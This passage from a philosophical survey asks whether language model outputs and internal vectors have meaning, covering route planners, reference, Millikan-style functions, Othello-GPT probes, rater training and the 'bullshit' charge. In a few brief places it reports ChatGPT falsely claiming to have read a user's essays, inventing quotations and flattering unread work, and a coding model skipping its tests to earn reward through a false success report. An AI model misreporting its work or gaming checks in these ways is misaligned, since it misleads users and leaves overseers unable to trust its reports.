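Designers play a larger role in older programs that write text. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel 2013) discusses route planners, which search a map database for the fastest route and insert the names and distances into ready-made sentences. If you ask for directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, step 110 may involve a roundabout on the way to Volgograd Street. Perhaps no person has ever thought of these directions as a whole. Nickel concludes that their content comes from the system and not from any engineer. A thermometer is different, because its designer can predict the reading from the temperature.

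Someone still has to answer for the directions if they are wrong, and Nickel thinks it would be absurd to hold the program accountable. He compares the program to eight-year-old Lisa, whose father, Bart, sends her to buy whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the brands or the exact price, so he leaves the details to her, but he is responsible for the purchase. Nickel calls the program's output "proxy speech". Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, also argue that artificial speakers can perform speech acts under certain conditions. Stone and Stojnić cite both works as defenses of the idea that older programs can speak as proxies for the people who build and run them.

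The proxy relationship explains who is responsible for the words, but not what they mean. When Lisa asks for flour, "flour" means flour because that is its meaning in English, whatever Bart had in mind. The designers of a route planner contribute more to the meaning than Bart does, because they wrote the rule that pairs a left turn in the data with the words "turn left". They never thought about the road to Irkutsk, but their rule covers it, much as the rule for bee dances covers an angle that no bee has danced before.

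Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's designers provide no such rule. A chatbot generally has no set of data to put into words, and no grammar that links its sentences to what they convey. Its output comes from calculations that training has tuned automatically. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and its reply invited her to send over "those pieces". No designer had decided that the program would need to refer to her essays, or that these words were the right way to do it.

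A developer could answer that she intended the chatbot's sentences, whatever they turned out to be, to have their ordinary English meanings. But that intention relies on English for those meanings, and it doesn't determine which meaning applies when a word has two. The company may still be answerable for what its chatbot tells people, as Bart is for the flour.

### The case against any meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the answer about Madrid has any literal meaning. Their argument is short:

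1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whatever produced them had the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of that kind.
3. So the words that language models produce have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend premise 1 with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention helps to determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to take it the other way. Intentions also seem to matter for words that depend on context. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if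 the speaker is comparing him with other children his age, but false if she is comparing him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even when a word is neither ambiguous nor dependent on context, something has to determine which conventions apply, because the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. They don't require the speaker to think about which conventions apply. If Sita's thought about a flying mammal leads her to say "bat", that connection is enough for an implicit intention.

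They support premise 2 by describing how models work. A program cuts the text into tokens that often don't match words or other units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same numerical code in both senses. Engineers also use the same kind of network for brain scans and proteins, and the codes don't show which kind of data they represent. They also say that developers train the model to predict tokens at every stage.

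Sita answers questions differently from a language model. If you ask her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she understands the question and remembers that the F train stops near the university. She could phrase her answer in several ways, but they would all express the same belief. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and the alternatives needn't have any content in common, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

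The point about "bat" is true of the text as it enters the network, but not of the later processing. As Stone and Stojnić explain, a modern language model adjusts its representation of each word to fit the surrounding text. Training pushes its representation of "racket" in one direction near words such as "tennis" and "serve", and in another near "din" and "banging". This doesn't show that the model has intentions, but the model can mark the distinction that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it loses. Their point about brain scans and proteins doesn't prove much either, since nerve impulses from the eye and the ear are also very similar.

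If Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument succeeds, any meaning the output seems to have comes from the user. They compare the model to an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like an English sentence, an example that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Someone who finds the trail reads it as if a competent speaker had written it, which gives it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. If a chatbot prints that a bat is a mammal that can fly, we take "bat" to mean the animal because that reading is more likely to teach us something, not because it is correct. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, similarly compares models to a thermometer, whose reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way.

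Ersatz meaning may explain how people learn from chatbots, but it makes the faults in some of their answers harder to describe. ChatGPT later told Guinzburg that it had read every word of her essays, and quoted lines that weren't in them. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, these sentences were false only on their most natural interpretation, not literally. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome and worry that the same reasoning would make much of human speech meaningless. Suppose a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it to a nurse. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed his instructions, although he didn't intend to give her any. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that he did intend to use those English words with their usual meanings, so a convincing counterexample has to involve a word the speaker never meant to use.

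### Meaning from a chain of use

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think that a model is more like a badly informed student than an ant whose tracks happen to form words. In their example, a student named Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts this claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

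On this view, a word's history can determine what it refers to, whether or not the model has access to that history. The word "Madrid" in a model's output can therefore refer to the city even though the model has never been there and its training gives it only the forms of words, from which nobody could work out what they refer to.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this works only if the model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant way, which might require an implicit intention to use words as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that such an intention is necessary. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark. He got the name from other speakers, but he isn't using it to refer to the emperor. The example shows that an intention can break a chain of use, but not that a chain needs an intention to continue.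 A model without intentions couldn't break the chain in this way, because it couldn't intend to use "Madrid" for something else.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggested in 2021 that a name used by a system can refer to the main source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this gives the wrong result when people share a name. Most of a model's information about the name "Muhammad" might come from texts about a famous boxer. If the model then told another Muhammad his credit score, its message would, on this proposal, be about the boxer.

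Mandelkern and Linzen end by imagining Izzy, who has been alone in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" We would probably say that his words refer to things he has never encountered. But Izzy wants to get out, so his case doesn't show that something with no desires or intentions could use words to refer.

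### Libraries and new names

A photocopied book has meaning even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Models produce new text, which is an obvious difficulty for this idea. Lederman and Mahowald start with simple programs that choose each word based on the few words before it, and argue that even entirely new text can get its meaning from the text that went in. They think this is partly because models are causally sensitive to whether people could understand the result.

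Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary language, English\*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If people had spoken English\* and the statistics of their texts had been the same, training would have produced the same model. They conclude that models are sensitive to patterns in text and not to whether anyone could understand it. But a photocopier would also have produced the same pages in either case, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. A process can therefore preserve meaning without detecting it. The important question is whether recombining words destroys their meaning, as careless copying by hand can. A model that follows the grammar and usage of its sources seems to avoid this.

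New names are a harder case for the library view. When someone asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it had no earlier history of referring to him. Lederman and Mahowald think that accommodating such cases makes the library view so complicated that it loses much of its appeal. A simpler explanation is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. They say the case supports this conclusion for anyone who gives some credence to interpretationism, roughly the view that to have such states is to behave in ways they would best explain.

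Stone and Stojnić imagine a human friend who writes the same description while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, whose history the friend has misremembered. They hold that the text is still about Robespierre, so the writer doesn't need to intend to refer to him. Some might disagree, since Luke's sentence is about Peano even though his description fits Gödel, and one could similarly say that the friend has written falsehoods about Barras.

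### Do words need intentions?

In more recent work (2025), Cappelen and Dever accept that chatbots have intentions. According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans. They argue that people make sense of chatbots by attributing beliefs and purposes to them, and that these attributions are reliable enough that philosophers should be cautious about rejecting them. Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't explain what a communicative intention would be in a system that works as ChatGPT does. Cappelen and Dever also point out that the impression of agency soon fades with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, but not with language models. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

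Stone and Stojnić instead reject premise 1, for people as well as machines. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. The contestant loses the point because the sentence is false. "Rats" has its ordinary meaning even though the contestant didn't intend to use that word.

According to Stone and Stojnić, the word a speaker has used depends on which item in their mental vocabulary produced it and where that item came from. English has two words spelled "racket". The word for sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the word for a noise began as an imitation of a sound. Models acquire both words from texts in which people used them, and select one or the other when they produce "racket". A chess program's output counts as a move in chess even though the program doesn't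 intend to follow the rules, and Stone and Stojnić think a chatbot's output counts as English in the same way.

This also accounts for Sita's bat. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false, and we can explain that without mentioning her intention. We can tell the two explanations apart in the quiz, where the contestant intended one word but selected another, and the sentence's meaning follows the selection. For ordinary words, this is a strong reply to premise 1.

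The argument is less convincing about pronouns. Stone and Stojnić think that linguistic rules determine what a pronoun refers to. They note that people find "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" odd. Readers take "her" to be a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher would make better sense, which suggests that they are following a rule. But other sentences allow several readings. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" could be either woman. Stone and Stojnić can say that each reading has a different underlying structure, but something must then determine which structure a chatbot's sentence has.

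### Words as copied devices

Millikan's theory explains why a word's history should matter. She holds that words and sentence forms have functions, which she calls stabilizing functions, because their effects have kept speakers and hearers using them. Grindrod (2024) applies this theory to language models in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*.

Like a bee dance, a sentence also needs a mapping onto the world to have content. Replacing "Spain" with "France" in the answer about Madrid changes the answer's truth conditions in a regular way. The mapping gives the sentence its truth conditions, whether or not a thought accompanies it.

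Grindrod therefore asks whether a model's words belong to the same line of copies as ours. He requires that a word's stabilizing function help explain why the word appears on a given occasion. The ant's trail fails this test because its resemblance to a sentence is a coincidence. But "Madrid" tends to follow "the capital of Spain is" in the training text because writers have used the name to tell readers about the city. Training makes the model sensitive to such patterns, so the word's function is part of why the model prints it. Grindrod concedes that this explanation depends on a massive analysis of past usage, and that the model therefore produces meaningful words in a "non-human way".

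The model does seem to be copying. If English speakers had given Madrid another name, the model would print that name, whereas the ant would leave the same trail. But a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the previous one, also passes this test. Grindrod denies that its words are meaningful, because its statistics are too shallow to reflect why people use those words. But Lederman and Mahowald began with similar programs to show that new text can inherit meaning.

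What each program copies may be a better basis for Grindrod's line. A bigram model could print "Madrid is the capital of the year", because each pair of neighbouring words is common. It copies words but cannot copy whole sentence forms. A large language model copies both, and on Millikan's theory sentence forms have functions and mappings of their own, so the model's sentences can have truth conditions. The bigram model's output may be only a string of words that each have a function.

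One could also object that the model's copying has the wrong cause. People keep making statements partly because of how hearers respond, but no hearer responds while a model learns to predict existing text. A machine that stamps out screwdrivers doesn't respond to whether they turn screws either, yet they are for turning screws because that is why people keep making them. Similarly, people keep using chatbots partly because the sentences inform them as other sentences do, so the old function still helps explain the copying.

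Later training can add a different function. ChatGPT called one of Guinzburg's essays "stunning" without having retrieved it. If training had favoured such praise because raters liked it, the model's habit of printing "stunning" would have the function of pleasing people. The word would keep its older function of telling readers that something is very good, just as words keep their functions when someone uses them to lie. If chatbots came to produce most of the praise people read, and readers stopped believing it, the word's function could change too.

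Words such as "that" remain difficult. Philosophers who don't rely on the speaker's intention to explain what these words refer to often appeal to pointing, intonation or what is visible, and a model that works only with text has little access to these. Grindrod suggests the word "that" may have more than one referent on the same occasion, one the speaker has in mind and another that is publicly available. A model's "that" might have only the public one.

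### What the model borrows

On these accounts, the content of "Madrid is the capital of Spain" belongs to the sentence and would be the same if a photocopier had produced it. A model producing the sentence therefore doesn't show that anything inside the model is about Madrid. Grindrod doubts that learning to predict text gives a model's internal states the kind of function that would make them about the world, but he thinks the model's words can have meaning even if its internal states lack that function.

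The model depends on other people for that meaning, but so do most speakers. Grindrod adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal directly with the thing named, as residents of Madrid do with their city, and can add to what others know about it. Consumers rely on producers. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of every name they use. A model that receives pictures from a camera might be an exception. Luke got "Peano" from others too, so this kind of borrowing doesn't make a model's sentence any less meaningful than his.

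Searle and Millikan would still disagree about whether the sentence's content is derived. For Searle, it comes from speakers' minds, whether a person or a model produces the sentence. On Millikan's theory, the content of the model's sentence comes from a history of use and is not derived from a mind.

The conventions of English determine what would make a model's sentence true, but the model's own calculations explain why it produces that sentence and not another. Suppose a tenant uploads her lease and a chatbot answers that the lease allows her to keep a tortoise. Perhaps nobody has written that sentence before, and no developer had her lease in mind. If a lawyer had given this answer instead of the opposite one, we would normally explain the choice by what the lawyer believed about the lease. To explain the model's choice in a similar way, we would have to find something inside the model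 that is about the lease.

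## Whether a language model's internal states have content of their own

When a chatbot reads a tenant's lease, its network turns the text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and calculates with them. If anything inside the model is about the lease, it is these vectors. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière published in February 2026, argues that such internal states can be about things outside language, whether or not anyone interprets them. The title alludes to Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how a computer's symbols could mean anything except to its users. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary entirely in Chinese. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a system's states can have content even if it has no understanding or mind, so they don't claim that language models have either.

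Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known argument for the opposite view in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers. Its replies about coconuts may seem sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, and Bender and Koller think it has no way to connect the signal with the fruit. Goldstein and Levinstein find it unclear what the octopus represents. They point out that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see.

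### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions, which roughly match Dretske's indication and function. A state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet. The people who wrote the training text dealt with the world, and their writing reflects this. For example, stories tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". A state that responds to patterns in the text can therefore carry second-hand information about what the text describes. The link may be loose because, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* notes, people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional.

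The second condition is harder, because a model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this task the model's proximate function. They argue that a model can also have an ultimate function, such as describing things accurately, which it performs by predicting tokens. Similarly, the pigment mechanism of Millikan's chameleon hides the animal by matching its background.

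Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine a counterpart of Swampman, a model that comes together by accident with the same weights as a trained one. It would print the same answers, but nothing would make some of them correct and others incorrect. Even brief further training would start to change that. So nobody could tell from a model's weights alone whether its states have content.

The argument has changed since the April 2023 preprint, which relied mainly on training with human ratings and treated learning within a prompt and text prediction as more speculative possibilities. A 2025 revision made prediction in limited domains a separate, second argument. The preprint also said that typical models trained on pictures and captions fail to represent the world. The revision says only that it is doubtful whether one such model does, and allows that others may inherit content from a language model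 inside them.

### A network that learned Othello

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce such states comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs, those discs flip to the player's colour, so one move can change many squares. The colours on the board determine which moves are legal next.

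In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3". They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the network came to give legal moves a high probability, although Othello has far too many possible positions for it to have memorised them. Li's team also trained a network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it did equally well on those games.

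To find out how the network did this, the researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. But this result alone doesn't show that the network keeps track of the board. Its internal numbers might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from those moves.

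The researchers therefore changed the network's internal states. Suppose, to simplify, that one internal number is 1 when a certain square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. If someone changes that number from 1 to −1 but leaves the list of moves alone, a network that uses the number to track the square should start to predict the moves that would be legal if the square were white. Othello-GPT's predictions did change in this way, even when no legal game could produce the altered board.

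On a historical account, such a state has the function of tracking the colour of a square, because doing so helped the network predict moves and training kept the state for that reason. When the researchers alter the state so that it represents a black square as white, it is false. This standard doesn't depend on anyone reading the state, and would apply even if nobody had looked for it.

The experiment has limits. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested networks on Othello, navigation and logic puzzles. They found that a network can pass the usual tests even though its internal model is not fully coherent. Goldstein and Levinstein also admit that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar, since they allow some strings of moves and forbid others. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that squares and discs are not parts of a language, and that the game has its own rules apart from the notation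 for its moves.

That seems right, but Othello is an unusually easy case. A list of moves determines the position on the board, so a network that follows the list correctly is also right about the board. A sentence that says when Darwin published his book doesn't determine when he published it, so a language model could follow the sentence correctly and still be wrong about the date.

### Predicting text about the world

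Goldstein and Levinstein apply the same reasoning to text in general. Training keeps arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error, and in their view an arrangement gets its function from helping to reduce that error. They use this to answer the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only reproduce statistical patterns. Representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words. A model continuing a physics textbook, for instance, would do better if it kept track of some physics. They add that humans also learn from statistical patterns, which nobody takes to show that humans represent nothing.

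*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* discusses an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick that suggests how a model might do this. The researchers gave models the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. Partway through the calculation, the network added a vector that changed its provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it could change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The models therefore seem to have a fairly general way of getting from a country to its capital.

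But training on prediction rewards whatever people usually write, even when it is false, so the model may have the vector because of texts about capitals and not because of the capitals themselves. Goldstein and Levinstein show that tracking the world can be a good way to predict text, but not that training would favour it over tracking what people write when the two differ.

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate writing that its makers have constructed, and doesn't directly represent the world. This claim is about the whole model, so states inside it could still be about something else. A 2026 conference paper, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, argues that after a model has learned to predict text, its internal states represent which words occur together, and that further training turns them towards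 what people believe. It also argues that a system can be competent at tasks that concern the world without representing the world.

### Learning within a prompt

Models can also pick up a task from a few examples in the text a user gives them. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, some examples that paired names for shades of red with the three numbers computers use to represent each colour. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it could then make correct predictions about shades of blue, which were not in the examples.

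Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that learning from examples in a prompt could give a model's states functions that concern the world, if the prompt sets a task whose success depends on the world. A prompt that asks for truthful answers or sets out a game might do this. But it is hard to see how selection happens here. The examples don't change the model's weights, and the model may answer only once, so nothing has had time to persist because it succeeded.

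Millikan's derived functions provide a better explanation. If earlier training favoured a mechanism for adapting to whatever task the text presents, the states that mechanism produces for a new task can have derived functions. The model's states could then be about shades of blue straight away, but only if the mechanism's history had already connected it with colours and not just with colour words. Learning within a prompt is therefore more an extension of the other two routes than a third route.

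### Ratings and what the raters believe

Training on ratings seems to provide the connection with the world that prediction lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine people comparing pairs of answers and preferring the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. During training on these preferences, states that help produce accurate answers persist because they carry the relevant information. Success now depends on how the world is, so these states acquire the function of tracking it.

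Grindrod objected that it would be odd if such a minor stage of training gave a model content, since models are already impressive before it begins. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is different from having content. A simple animal can have states with content, and a small amount of training can introduce a standard of correctness. This is a fair reply, provided the ratings do introduce that standard.

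Their example assumes that the raters recognise the truth. Suppose instead that raters compare a hundred pairs of answers, each with one true and one false, and prefer the true answer in only ninety. The table shows how often they would prefer the answers of two models.

| What the model's answers follow | Preferred where the raters are right (90 pairs) | Preferred where the raters are wrong (10 pairs) | Total |
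|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| What the raters believe | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Training would favour the second model, but only if a model could learn what the raters believed. A dog being trained to find explosives is a useful comparison. Its trainer gives it a treat whenever it sits beside a parcel she thinks contains explosives, but she has mislabelled ten parcels in a hundred. If the ten have nothing in common that the dog can smell, it will learn to respond to explosives, and its occasional undeserved treats will make little difference. But if all ten have the same brand of tape, it may learn to respond to explosives or that tape.

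Similarly, if the raters' ten mistakes are slips by tired people, a model can't learn to match them. Its states then succeeded because they tracked the facts, and they can have the function of doing so. But if the raters all share a popular misconception, the model can learn that too, and training will favour it for repeating it.

In that case, the model differs from the frog. A frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food, so a tendency to snap at pellets doesn't help to explain why frogs have the signal. A model that repeats a shared mistake gets the same reward as it does for a true answer. Truth can't explain why the ten mistaken answers are rewarded, though for the ninety true ones, approval may be only the means by which truth earns a reward, as swallowing is only the means by which a fly feeds the frog.

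So the function can vary from state to state. A state that has helped only with questions the raters judged correctly, perhaps about capital cities, can have the function of tracking capital cities. Millikan's rule is to describe a function in the most general terms that explain its success. If a state helped with all hundred answers, this rule favours saying that it tracks what the raters believe. An answer that repeated their misconception would then be a false English sentence, but the state that produced it might be accurate.

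Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires that some of a model's states survived training because they helped with accuracy in particular. This is harder to show because, in practice, raters also consider whether an answer is helpful or harmless, and may simply like its tone. The claim is plausible for some states, but we can't tell which ones just from the fact that the model was trained on ratings.

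### Rewards without raters

If a program checks a model's answers, a misconception may go unrewarded even if many people share it. For example, a program can multiply two large numbers and reward the model only for giving the same result. For arithmetic, this puts the model in a position much closer to the frog's.

But a program may also compare the answer with a solution that a person wrote. If ten solutions in a hundred are wrong, the table applies again, with the solutions' author in place of the raters. The programming model that learned to skip its tests earned its rewards from a false report of success. Automatic checking therefore removes people's mistakes from the reward only to the extent that the checking program responds to the facts.

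The same applies in principle to physical outcomes. Suppose engineers reward a robot for putting a cup on a tray, and use a scale under the tray to detect the cup. A stone of the same weight would also earn the reward. If the robot never comes across such stones, cups will be part of the explanation of its success, but if it often uses stones, its states may come to be about anything of that weight.

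Animals have the same problem, since a drug can trigger a brain's reward signal without providing anything the animal needs. But an animal whose reward signal is wrong too often will probably die without offspring, so natural selection tends to keep the signal connected with food. Developers can similarly keep a model's rewards connected with the facts by replacing a checking program that rewards bad answers. Someone has to notice the problem first, though, so people's judgement still plays a part.

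### A second-hand link to the world

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training on ratings is a form of selection, but argues that the model borrows its connection with the world from the raters. A rater compares an answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. By contrast, the frog whose signals have content is itself the one that eats or goes hungry. The fly's movements also control the frog's signal, whereas no fire affects a model while it learns the word "fire", because the model only receives text by people who have encountered fires.

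Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people also learn a great deal secondhand. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our thoughts can still be about it because we are connected to it through a chain of other people, some of whom have dealt with it directly. A language model, they argue, is one more link in such a chain. They accept that the model depends on people for its connection with the world, but they think this explains how its states came to have content rather than showing that they have none.

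This reply also helps with the raters' mistakes. If a teacher is wrong about ten facts in a hundred, a pupil may get full marks for repeating all hundred, but we don't conclude that the pupil's beliefs are only about the teacher's opinions. The pupil, however, has also learned about metal, weight and heat directly, by sight and touch, and may later discover that the teacher was wrong. A model that has learned only from text has no such independent contact with the world, and in a 2026 blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the authors acknowledge that this complete dependence makes it substantially different from living things.

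The disagreement is therefore about whether a system must have direct contact with the world before it can acquire content at second hand. The two conditions don't require such contact, so a critic has to add that requirement and justify it. Cojocariu argues that words connect with the world only through experience, such as a child's encounters with cats before she learns the word "cat". Someone who explains content by function rather than experience is unlikely to accept that.

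Cojocariu also imagines people who settle on Mars and take a language model from Earth with them. The settlers' use of words soon changes, because "outside" now means a place without breathable air. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states follow text about a world and not the world itself.

However, the example seems to show that the model is out of date, which is not the same as lacking content. A letter from Earth with the same advice would be just as dangerous, and we would still understand what it was about. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes having content from being able to detect and correct a new error. A model may inherit the results of people's past corrections, but after training, a new fact can't affect its answers unless something supplies it. With a pressure sensor,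 the Mars model might detect its mistake and correct its advice, but the advice could be mistaken only if it was already about going outside.

### Cameras, bodies and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model doesn't need a camera or a body for its internal states to have content of their own, since they think text and the right training can be enough. They also argue that adding a camera or a body isn't enough without the right training. For example, a model called CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions. Both the pictures and the words carry information about the world, but the training rewards only correct matches, so they doubt that CLIP's states have the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching requires. Other models attach an image-processing system to a language model that has already been trained. The combined model keeps any content the language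 model's states already have, but the attachment doesn't provide that content.

In a robot system called SayCan, for example, a language model breaks a request to bring an apple into steps, such as finding the apple and picking it up, and other parts of the system carry them out. The language model was not trained on whether the robot succeeded, so the movement of the robot's arm gives the model's states no new function.

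Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with a 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues, in which a program explored a simulated room. When it looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The researchers then moved the objects, told the program to pick up a dax, and rewarded it if it chose the right one. The name helped the program only if it led to the right object, so Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the program's states were about the objects, even though the objects were simulated.

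Newer robots are more like this program than like SayCan. In their 2026 post, the authors mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, which are trained on a combination of images, language, the robot's sense of its own position, and its movements. At least some internal states of these models persist because they help the robot choose actions that change the world in the intended way. On the two conditions, the case for content is stronger for these models than for a text-only model because of how they are trained, not simply because they have a body.

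In a system that combines language models with tools, any content could belong to the original model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning component, or a loop of actions that continues over time. Suppose a program for tenants has one model that reads a lease and saves the note "tortoises allowed", and another that later reads the note and writes to the landlord. The words in the note have their ordinary English meaning, and each model's states may have functions from its own training. If the developers also trained the two models together and rewarded them for correct letters, the process of saving and reading notes may have a selected function too. If an engineer just connected two finished models, that process has only the function she intended.

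Reynolds treats the language model and the records, tools and human checkers available for a task as a single system, because all of them affect which mistakes can be corrected. This is a sensible way to assess whether the system will catch a mistake about the lease. That doesn't show that the whole system has content, and Reynolds says it needn't be a thinking subject. A checker who knows the law can make the letter more reliable without changing what the language model's states are about.

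A model's states may also have contents for which we have no words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest this because models have such unusual training and standards of success, even though people wrote the text they are trained on. On Neander's account, the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, a content that doesn't match any ordinary word for prey. A model might have a state that responds to countries' capitals, to cities that people wrongly take for capitals, and to a few company headquarters, because grouping them together helped it answer questions. A researcher who labelled this state "capital city" would count some of its responses as errors when they were correct by the standard its training had set.

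## The charge that language models produce bullshit

Some critics object to chatbots' true answers as well as their false ones. Whether a chatbot correctly dates *On the Origin of Species* to 1859 or wrongly dates it to 1869, they think it is producing plausible words without concern for the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt analysed this kind of speech in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*.

### Liars and bullshitters

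Suppose a customer asks three shop assistants whether a vacuum cleaner has a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust. An honest assistant reads the box and tells her what it says. A liar reads the box, sees that the vacuum has no HEPA filter, and says it has one. A bullshitter says it has one without checking, because that answer will sell the vacuum.

For Frankfurt, the liar pays attention to the truth, as the honest assistant does, but in order to hide it. He can't lie unless he thinks he knows what the truth is. The bullshitter needn't believe anything about the filter, and what he says may happen to be true. He misleads the customer about what he is doing, since she thinks he is telling her about the machine. Frankfurt called bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are" because the bullshitter ignores the truth altogether.

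It is less clear whether bullshit always involves this kind of deception. Frankfurt says that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", but elsewhere he says the defining feature of bullshit is indifference to how things are. One of his examples is advertising that suggests smokers are as brave as cowboys. The advertisers hardly expected anyone to think they believed this.

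### The case against ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow include both versions by defining bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, as the shop assistant does, and soft bullshit if he doesn't.

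They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions:

1. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth.
2. If it does have intentions, they follow its design, which aims at convincing text and not at accurate text.
3. So in either case it doesn't intend to tell the truth.
4. So it is indifferent to the truth of what it writes.

A rock doesn't intend to tell the truth either, and Hicks and his colleagues agree that calling one a bullshitter would be absurd. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and seems to perform speech acts by itself.

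A speaking clock is a hard case for the argument that language models bullshit because they lack intentions. The clock has no intentions either, and it produces sentences that sound like statements, but nobody thinks it is bullshitting when it announces the right time. A defender of the argument could reply that engineers designed the clock to tell the time and designed ChatGPT to sound human. But then the charge depends on what the model was designed to do rather than on its lack of intentions.

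The claim about design is also less secure than it was. It fits a model trained only to predict text, but developers who also reward a model for correct answers are designing it partly for accuracy, even if they don't fully succeed.

Hicks and his colleagues also want people to stop calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations". A person who hallucinates has an abnormal experience and fails to perceive what is there. A language model doesn't perceive anything, and it produces its false sentences by the same process as its true ones. They add that the word lets developers blame the model and wrongly suggests that connecting it to better sources would fix the problem. They cite tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT still made many mistakes when it could use the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha. Models have since become far better at mathematics, but that doesn't answer the charge, because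 Hicks and his colleagues think a model is bullshitting even when it is right.

### Whether a model can produce hard bullshit

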